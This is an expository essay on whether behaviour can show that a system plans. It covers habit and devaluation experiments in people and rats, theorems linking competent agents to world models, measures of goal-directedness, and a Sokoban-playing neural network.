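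| A food becomes disgusting | Works for it throughout | Works for it until the food arrives and tastes bad | Works less for it from the first occasion |
| An unusual route leads to a reward | Ignores the reward throughout | Repeats the choice it just made, and corrects this only after more trials | Next time picks the choice that usually leads to that place |

### Muscles that no longer help

Several muscles move the wrist, so many patterns of muscle activity can produce the same force. According to a common theory, the nervous system picks the pattern that takes the least effort, and models based on this theory predict much normal muscle activity.

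Suppose two muscles pull in the same direction. If aᵢ is the activity of muscle i and pᵢ is its strength, the force is F = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂. If effort is a₁² + a₂², the pattern with the least effort is

aᵢ = F pᵢ / (p₁² + p₂²)

For a force of 2 and strengths of 1, each muscle has an activity of 1, and the effort is 2. If the first muscle loses all its strength, the best response is to rest it and double the activity of the second, for an effort of 4. Someone who keeps the two muscles equally active has to double both, for an effort of 8. The force is correct either way, so an observer who saw only the movement would miss the difference.

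*Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) tested which of these things people do. Fifteen volunteers, including two of the researchers, each took part in at least one of four experiments. They moved a cursor to 16 targets arranged in a circle by pushing against a device that held the wrist still. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer could move the cursor according to this activity instead of the actual force. The researchers could then "cut" a muscle by leaving its activity out of the computer's calculation.

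Six people practised moving to targets while a computer simulated cutting one of their muscles. They could still reach nearby targets by working the neighbouring muscles harder, but they also worked the useless muscle harder. Its activity rose to almost three times its earlier level and did not decline over 768 movements, about an hour and a half of practice. They were aiming for a different wrist force and producing it with their usual mix of muscles. When the computer instead made one muscle's effect erratic, which spoiled people's aim, they kept using that muscle as much as before.

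De Rugy and colleagues tested whether the nervous system had ignored the cursor because it conflicted with sensations from the wrist. They temporarily damaged a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while stretching it, which reduced its force by between 15 and 72 per cent but left its sense organs working. People then activated the damaged muscle 1.8 times as much as before, although a least-effort calculation gave only 1.17 times. To test the possibility that the nervous system cannot produce the required patterns at all, the researchers had five people keep their palm down while the computer simulated a wrist with the palm up. People produce suitable patterns whenever they really turn the palm up, but here their muscle activity stayed closer to the pattern for their actual posture.

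These results are hard to reconcile with a nervous system that keeps an accurate model of the muscles and recalculates the best pattern whenever they change. They don't rule out planning, because a planner with a false model would also make persistent mistakes, and de Rugy and colleagues acknowledge that the brain might use a model that it cannot correct within two hours. People also weren't following a completely fixed rule, since they quickly learned to aim for a different force.

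### A cheaper way to walk

At a given speed, people tend to step at the rate that uses the least energy. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, changed which rate used the least energy by having nine people walk on a treadmill in motorized knee braces. In one condition, the braces resisted the knees more when people took quicker steps, which moved the lowest-energy rate below the usual one. In the other, the braces resisted more when people took slower steps, which moved the lowest-energy rate above the usual one.

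For the first 12 minutes, people kept to their usual step rate. They then spent 15 minutes trying quick and slow steps, partly to a metronome. When they could choose freely again, they immediately shifted towards the rate that used less energy. They ended up stepping 5.7 per cent more slowly in the first condition, which used 8.1 per cent less energy than their old rate, and 6.9 per cent faster in the second, which used 4.0 per cent less.

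The researchers then used the metronome to hold people at an inefficient step rate and switched it off. Everyone passed the old preferred rate within ten seconds on the way to the new one. Selinger and colleagues consider this too fast for the body's known direct sensors of energy use, and conclude that people had stored a prediction of which rate used the least energy. When the braces stopped resisting, people kept walking at nearly the new rate for several minutes, although it was now inefficient. A stored prediction would explain both results.

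To examine how the change begins, Selinger, Wong and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, with 36 people in the condition that favours slower steps. Only six adapted without help, with a time constant of about 66 seconds, or 120 steps. Their steps had varied more than the other participants' even before the braces began to resist, so they had probably sampled more of the alternatives by accident.

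The others adapted only after a particular experience. Those whose first metronome session used quick steps, which took more energy, went back to their old rate within seconds. Those who first walked at 15 per cent below their old rate, where steps took less energy, drifted to 6.6 per cent below it, with a time constant of about 20 steps. They had not yet walked at that final rate with the braces resisting, so they could not have been choosing the best rate they had already tried. They seem to have kept adjusting their steps as long as each adjustment saved energy. A third group followed a metronome through the whole range of rates but finished at the old one, and did not adapt. The comparison between quick and slow steps rests on groups of four or five people.

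Why would people ignore a cheaper option for so long? Selinger and colleagues compared two models of learning. In each, the walker has a predicted cost Q(a) for every step rate a and chooses the rate with the lowest prediction. The simpler model corrects only the prediction for the rate the walker has just used:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where r is the cost the walker experiences and α, the learning rate, is 0.5. Before the braces resist, the predicted cost is 1 at the usual rate and 1.001 at a rate 1 per cent slower. The braces raise the actual cost at the usual rate to 1.25. After one step, the prediction for that rate rises to 1.125, the slower rate now looks cheaper, and the walker starts exploring. Most people did not do this.

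In the second model, the walker at first adds the same correction to its prediction for every rate. The two predictions become 1.125 and 1.126, so the usual rate still looks best. The walker begins to learn the energy use of each rate separately only after a step takes less energy than expected. This matches what happened after slow steps. The model compares options internally, but it learns their energy use from real steps. A steeper energy penalty may not be enough to start this learning. *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation* (Simha, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that a steeper penalty did not make walkers adapt.

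The people in the wrist experiments may have been stuck for the same reason. They practised for much longer than 12 minutes, but nobody guided them through the muscle pattern that takes less effort. If people kept using that pattern after being guided through it, their habits would look less fixed than de Rugy and colleagues suggest.

Later work has extended the walking result and found limits to it. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reports that people also change the width of their steps to save energy, and that they adopt an uneven gait if a treadmill makes it take less energy than an even one. The evidence that people save energy is less clear when speed and terrain vary, or when a device pulls at the waist, which changes energy use more drastically. Researchers also don't know how the body senses its energy use. In one experiment, they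 varied the gases people breathed so that oxygen was highest and carbon dioxide lowest at an unusual step rate, as if that rate saved energy, but people kept to their normal rate.

People may also care about something other than energy. McAllister and colleagues describe cyclists who preferred to pedal at about twice their most economical rate, although this used only about 5 per cent more energy. McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues (2022), in *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, had ten people choose between walking in a crouch on the flat and walking upright uphill. They accepted slopes where walking upright used more energy than crouching but strained individual muscles less. An experimenter who assumed that they were minimizing energy would wrongly have concluded that they chose badly. De Rugy and colleagues tried to avoid this problem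 by making changes that should require a new muscle pattern whichever plausible quantity people were minimizing.

### Food that has lost its value

In the wrist and walking experiments, people could discover the change only by moving, so even a planner might respond slowly. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) taught animals about a change separately from the action it affected. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without having to press. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for by making them ill after they ate it. The control rats acquired an equally strong aversion to the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

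The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Trial and error cannot explain it either, because no rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. This could not happen during the test, when the lever delivered nothing, so the whole session works like a first trial. Rats may press less and less as they find that no food comes, but this applies equally to both groups.

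Researchers who study learning from reward describe the two possibilities as *model-free* and *model-based* control. A model-free learner stores one value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. A model-based learner has a *world model*, information from which it can predict what its actions will lead to, and works out an action's value when it needs to choose:

value of pressing = chance that a press brings food × current value of the food

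Suppose one press in ten brings a pellet worth 10, so both learners value a press at 1. If the pellet's value falls to zero, the model-based learner immediately values a press at zero, but the model-free learner still values it at 1 and can change that value only by pressing more.

The rats must therefore have known which food the lever produced and used what they had since learned about that food. This doesn't show that they searched, because a rat could pass the test if the lever reminded it of the pellet, the pellet reminded it of being ill, and the resulting disgust made it press less. This chain of associations contains a simple world model, but it doesn't require the rat to consider any alternative to pressing.

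After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they tend to keep pressing, which researchers call a habit. Pool, Gera and colleagues note in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* that habits form faster when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. Giving rats a choice between two actions during training can keep them flexible even after extensive training.

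### Trying to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of training in people. Thirty-one volunteers pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days changed their behaviour less.

In five experiments, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018) tried to produce habits through training. The last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure, but outside a scanner.

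| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a button for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
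| Press a button for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told people it would receive no more shocks. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent, while responses to the other signal fell by only 2 per cent. Longer training did not reliably reduce this flexibility in any of the five experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. The Amsterdam group also took a quick test in which each snack's signal appeared 27 times. On average, they pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other.

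A larger, preregistered study by Pool and colleagues had much the same result. It repeated Tricomi's procedure with more than 300 people in four laboratories and found no significant effect of training. When Pool and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones, they found that people adjusted to the loss of value after both moderate and extensive training. The adjustment was somewhat smaller after extensive training (0.41 against 0.54 on a standardized scale), but not significantly so. In an unplanned analysis, extensive training did seem to create habits in people with low stress, while people with high stress already behaved habitually after moderate training.

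People may pass these tests in ways that rats cannot. In the snack experiments, de Wit and colleagues told participants every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they no longer wanted a snack. Anyone who remembered this could follow the rule "stop when you don't want the snack" without predicting anything. This rule plays the same role as the driver's rule about the radio.

These experiments don't show that people lack habits. Participants sometimes still responded for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues suggest that deliberate control may override habits in a quiet laboratory, or that habits need longer to form. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. A person who fails a test by continuing to respond may have a strong habit or weak deliberate control. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports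 that people whose behaviour seemed habitual on an earlier test had knowledge of the outcomes that could have guided it.

### Planning in a two-step choice

A devaluation test surprises each subject once, but a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed in 2011 does so many times. A person first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second screen, but on 30 per cent of trials it leads to the other symbol's screen. On the second screen the person chooses again and may win money, with chances that drift slowly over the session.

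A simpler version with two boats and two islands shows how the task could separate the two kinds of control. The north boat goes to the north island 70 per cent of the time and the south island otherwise, and the south boat goes to the south island 70 per cent of the time and the north island otherwise. A traveller who values both boats and both islands at 0.5 takes the north boat, lands unexpectedly on the south island and finds money there.

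A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of the north boat to 0.75 and takes it again. A model-based learner raises the value of the south island to 0.75 and works out what each boat is now worth:

north boat = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

south boat = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

It therefore switches to the south boat, although the money came after a trip on the north one. This calculation is a small search over two options. The choice right after an unusual crossing is the most informative, because the model-free learner later also learns that the south boat pays, and the two learners become harder to tell apart.

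Daw and colleagues found that a reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner. But the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as it would for a planner. They concluded that people combine both kinds of control.

Repeating the surprise has a cost, because the subject has time to learn a rule for it. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed this with simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). In the example with boats, a traveller could learn four responses:

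| Last trip | Next boat |
|---|---|
| Money on the north island | North |
| No money on the north island | South |
| Money on the south island | South |
| No money on the south island | North |

After the unexpected reward on the south island, this traveller takes the south boat, as the planner does. But the table contains no information about where the boats go, and the traveller compares nothing when using it. A model-free learner can acquire the table by treating the result of the last trip as part of its current situation and learning which boat brings the most reward in each case. Akam and his co-authors also simulated a learner that uses recent rewards to infer which destination is currently better and has a stored response for each possibility. Both kinds of learner can look model-based even under fairly sophisticated analyses. In some altered versions of the task, an ordinary model-free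 learner can also look like a planner under the standard analysis, though correcting the analysis can largely fix this.

Some evidence suggests that the task nevertheless measures something related to planning. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which people who seemed more model-based on the two-step task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. A third study found a moderate correlation of the same kind. A table of responses learned during the two-step task would not help in a devaluation test, so the correlation suggests that at least some people use knowledge of outcomes in both. Model-free scores did not predict performance after devaluation in any of the three studies, so it is doubtful that they measure habit.

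A more direct test would be to tell the traveller that the boats have exchanged routes. A planner would use the new routes on the next trip, while someone who followed the table would keep choosing the boat that used to be right. The test would work only a few times, because a traveller who heard the announcement often enough could learn a second table and switch to it when told.

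## What can be proved about a system's inside from its behaviour

A finite record of behaviour cannot prove, on its own, that a system searches. A lookup table that pairs each situation in the record with the observed response would reproduce the record without predicting or comparing anything. Stronger conclusions need extra assumptions, for example about how much the system can store or how many different goals it can pursue.

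In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue that sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. Suppose programmers write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour without working out any of its replies. Block credits it with the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's use of language, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

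### How large the table must be

Suppose a system observes one of k possible things at each step and has to respond every time. A table that covers every possible history of up to T steps needs this many entries:

k + k² + … + kᵀ

With ten possible observations and 20 steps, a lookup table needs about 10²⁰ entries, or a hundred million terabytes at one byte each. A table for conversation would be far larger. Block considered the objection that there are perhaps 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. If the person types half the sentences and the table stores only one reply to each, 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

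Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Anyone studying how a real system works can take physical limits into account. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated how long such a machine could keep up a conversation, given the age of the universe and the time signals take to travel. His summary, *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), puts the limit at a few seconds.

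These numbers rule out a complete table for a rich set of situations, but not a smaller table with one entry for each situation that testers tried. Testers can guard against such a table by choosing new situations at random once the system is finished. If there are 10²⁰ possible situations and the table has 10¹² entries, the chance that it contains a randomly chosen situation is one in a hundred million.

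A large number of possible situations doesn't rule out a short rule either, since the program that divides the number of counters by four can handle a pile of any size. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine, with a modest number of stored conversations and a set of tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which turned a user's words into a psychiatrist's questions. A system that handles many new situations must contain something more compact than a table, but this could be a set of heuristics.

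### Competence at many goals

More can be proved about a system that can pursue many different goals on request. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such a system's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. Their theorem rests on assumptions about the environment, the goals and the system's competence.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. At least two actions are available. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities, which can be used to simulate the environment.

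A simple goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states, or take a chosen action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. The agent must also accept goals that combine simple ones, either as a sequence of up to n simple goals or as a choice between such sequences, where n is the depth of the goal. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or, if that looks too difficult, find an engineer and report the fault.

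The competence assumption is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent never chooses at random, but they assume nothing about how it learned or what is inside it.

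Under these conditions, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 100, and at most 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if n is large enough. But with the same δ and a depth of 100, the agent may have learned nothing useful about a rare transition with probability 0.001, because the maximum error is about 0.005, five times the probability itself.

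### One transition

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals and watching which one it pursues. Suppose a robot stands at a door that opens with probability 0.7 each time the robot presses a button. An observer who does not know this figure asks the robot to press ten times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit itself before the first press by stepping left for "at most" or right for "more than". Its chances are:

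| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | At most 8 |

As the observer raises r, the best possible robot switches from right to left at r = 7. It would switch there only if the door's true probability were between about 0.645 and 0.741. With 100 presses it would switch at r = 70, which narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704. The observer learns the range from the robot's first steps, without needing to see the door open.

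A less competent robot's choices show less precisely where the switch must come. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose wrongly at r = 6, since a 0.350 chance of success is more than half of 0.650, and also at r = 7. It cannot choose wrongly at 5 or 8, where the worse choice has less than half the better choice's chance of success, so the observer still knows roughly where the switch must come.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so they violated the competence assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

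The result does not hold when all goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every such goal while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If pressing the button is more likely to open the door than kicking the door is, the best agent presses the button whether the chances are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8, because it only needs to know which action is more likely to work.

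The theorem also doesn't apply to a system with one fixed goal. An experimenter can't give *E. coli* a state to reach, so its nearly ideal growth on lactose doesn't show that it contains a model of its surroundings. According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changes in the environment rather than the goal, and shows that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a model of causes and effects.

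### A model without a search

Richens and colleagues note that they have proved that the agent's policy, the rule linking situations and goals to actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose the designer of the robot at the door calculated the chances beforehand and gave it the rule "step left if r is 7 or more, otherwise step right". An observer could work out the door's probability from this rule as easily as from a robot that calculated the odds each time, even though a robot following the rule doesn't predict outcomes or compare options.

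An enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract an accurate model of the environment from it. The theorem therefore shows what information a capable agent has acquired, but not whether the agent searches.

Researchers who study neural networks often use a stricter definition of a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that a simple function, such as a probe, can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. An equally simple function must not be able to read that state directly from the input, since the network would then have contributed nothing. They think it is unhelpful to say that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it predicts the next board perfectly by looking up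 the sequence of moves in a table. Their definition covers only the present state of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues are concerned with what actions lead to. A system can therefore have a world model by one definition but not the other.

### Knowledge in pieces

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so it is unrealistic to assume the same level of competence at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that this assumption always fails eventually for an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state. For any δ below 1, the agent does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best one to complete each step is only 37 per cent as likely to complete 100 steps in a row. This does not contradict the earlier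 theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance, but few real agents will satisfy the theorem's assumption at great depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They construct goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition, much like the bets on the door. If δ is below 0.5 and the agent is competent at these goals, the error for that transition is at most

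1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.007, compared with 0.065 from Richens and colleagues' formula. The agent can perform very badly elsewhere without affecting the result.

However, the procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. Developers could use it to check what an agent knows about a test environment they already understand, but not to learn new facts about that environment. Lu and colleagues also show that an agent's failures are hard to interpret. When an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices would have been good. The agent might therefore have wrong beliefs, or it might have correct beliefs and plan badly.

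One demonstration used an agent built to plan its route through a 625-state maze with a standard search algorithm and a model learned from limited experience. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck going in circles when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified transitions instead. The demonstration shows that the procedure can find the reliable parts of a planner's model, but it could not have shown whether an unfamiliar agent plans.

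### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful behaviour requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that a brain must model its surroundings to regulate them successfully and efficiently. Engineers later developed the idea into the internal model principle, which also appears in the theory of how cells control their enzymes.

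The theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how much outcomes vary, not how good they are, so it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the weather is either cold or warm, and a room is comfortable if the heater is on in cold weather and off in warm weather. A regulator that follows this pattern always makes the room comfortable, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. The entropy is also zero for a regulator that does the reverse and always makes the room uncomfortable.

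Conant and Ashby proved that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, R = h(S). Suppose in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make its outcomes less varied by favouring whichever of the two is already more common, so it is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing its outcomes, which leaves a fixed action for each state.

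The theorem shows much less than the paper's title suggests. The "model" is only the function h, which in the heating example is a two-entry table that maps cold to on and warm to off. The table cannot be used to predict tomorrow's weather or what would happen if the heater stayed off. Richens and colleagues point out that h could even assign the same action to every state. The theorem also does not cover every good regulator. If two heaters work equally well, a regulator that chooses between them at random is still optimal, although its action is no longer a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but set them aside as unnecessarily complex.

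Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator, by changing what counts as having a model. In their version, an observer specifies which combined states of the agent and its environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a set R that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret each internal state x of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states

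ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives information, in roughly the way that a careful reasoner's beliefs would.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it a single, unchanging belief that the environment is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue. Because the theorem applies to both, the observer can't tell from good regulation alone whether a system's model is trivial, and has to look at how its internal states change.

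### Measuring goal-directedness

Even if behaviour cannot reveal a system's mechanism, it might show how far the system acts as though it had a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, which means predicting the system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. On his account, attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

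In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and two co-authors turned this into a statistical test. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the test calculates the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than "just a device". It favours simple goals over complicated ones and allows for the agent sometimes acting at random.

In a simplified case, a mouse meets a fork ten times, with cheese on a different side each time, and always turns towards the cheese. If an agent that seeks cheese would turn the right way 95 per cent of the time, the probability of ten correct turns is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. For a device that turns at random it is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, so the record favours the agent by about 600 to 1. But a device that always turns towards the smell of cheese would be certain to make ten correct turns, so the record slightly favours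 it over the agent. The conclusion therefore depends on which devices the observer considers and how probable each one seemed beforehand. Success in a large maze with shifting walls would be evidence against many simple devices, but perhaps not against every compact rule.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a verdict. They take a goal, such as reaching the cheese, and consider a range of imaginary agents that pursue it with different degrees of skill but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They then find the imaginary agent that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single choice among m actions, the score is

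average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/m)

If the mouse turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that turns at random scores 0. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because consistent avoidance counts as equally strong evidence that the cheese matters to the mouse.

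The score does not change if the observer doubles the value of the cheese, and it is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. It can be higher for systems that make more decisions, because they have more opportunities to show a pattern. But it depends only on what the system does in each situation, so the program that searches through the counter game and the program that divides by four would get identical scores for winning.

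MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a set of possible goals for the one that fits best. The set must not be too broad, because any behaviour fits some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) made this precise in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* by proving that a system's behaviour involves no randomness if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of environment and goal. Random behaviour can never be the single best policy, because if a mixture of actions is optimal, each action in the mixture is just as good. Since any fixed rule is optimal for some goal, McGregor and colleagues question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

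That last result changes if the system has limited resources. For example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Any fixed rule fails, because he either takes the first exit or misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds one time in four, the best a driver without a memory can do. An observer who assumed he had a normal memory would think his behaviour irrational. The observer has to assume something about what is inside a system to judge whether its behaviour is the best available.

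Some formal versions of the intentional stance apply to a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, gives a test of whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs about hidden facts would, and whether its actions are best given those beliefs and a specified goal. Passing this test takes more than good behaviour, but the observer still has to supply the problem the system is supposed to be solving.

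### Is there an objective measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measure shows only how well a system fits the model the observer chose. The observer must decide how to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese only when it is hungry. The observer must also decide what to include in the model. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical.

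Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system is enough to determine its goal, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks only sorted data points into classes, and the classifiers saw only the raw weights, not the networks' activity. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifiers they used.

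The best reply is that a measurement can depend on the observer's choices and still be about the system. A car's speed depends on what the observer measures it against, but everyone who measures it against the road should get the same answer. Similarly, observers who agree that the cheese is the goal and agree on the mouse's options will also agree that one mouse scores 0.19 and another 0.69. Virgo and colleagues make a similar point about their theorem. They say the observer chooses how to interpret a system, but they follow Dennett in treating the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

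Experiments can also settle some questions about how to describe a goal. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, an experimenter can replace the cheese with bread, move it, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see which descriptions still predict where the mouse goes. These tests can show that the mouse is after food in general rather than that piece of cheese. But they might not distinguish a mouse that compares routes from one that follows its nose.

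## A Sokoban-playing network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box on the wrong target can block the way to another. One careless push can make a level impossible, though this may not be apparent until many moves later. In 2019 a research group trained a neural network that solved nearly all ordinary levels, and its behaviour suggested that it planned. Other researchers have since studied its internal activity and weights, so we can compare what its behaviour suggested with what they found inside it.

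### A network with no planning module

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. To update the numbers at a square, a layer combines them with those at neighbouring squares, the current view of the board and a rough summary of the numbers across the whole board, using the same weights at every square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. A final stage turns the result into a step up, down, left or right.

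Each training level had four boxes on an eight-by-eight floor. The network received rewards for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Training made rewarded moves more likely. Nobody showed the network a solution or built in a procedure for trying out moves. This is model-free training, though the network may still learn to predict the next board.

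After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it had not been trained on. A large network without memory solved 96 per cent, and a network with a built-in module for simulating future boards solved 84 per cent.

### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples and make good use of extra time to think.

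DRC did all of this. When it trained on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version, with one layer run once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while it went on updating its memory, raised its success rate on harder levels by about 5 per cent. A network with an ordinary memory, not arranged like a board, gained nothing from the extra steps.

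A set of heuristics could produce the first two signs. Success on new levels rules out a table of memorized solutions, but a rule such as "never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" works on any level. Because DRC uses the same weights at every square, it could learn such a rule in one place and apply it everywhere on the board, with seven boxes as well as with four.

The benefit from waiting is better evidence of planning, since a rule that answers at once can't improve with more time. But some heuristics take time too. In the counter game, a program could find the remainder by repeatedly subtracting four. It would take longer on a larger pile and make mistakes if stopped early, even though it never compares two moves.

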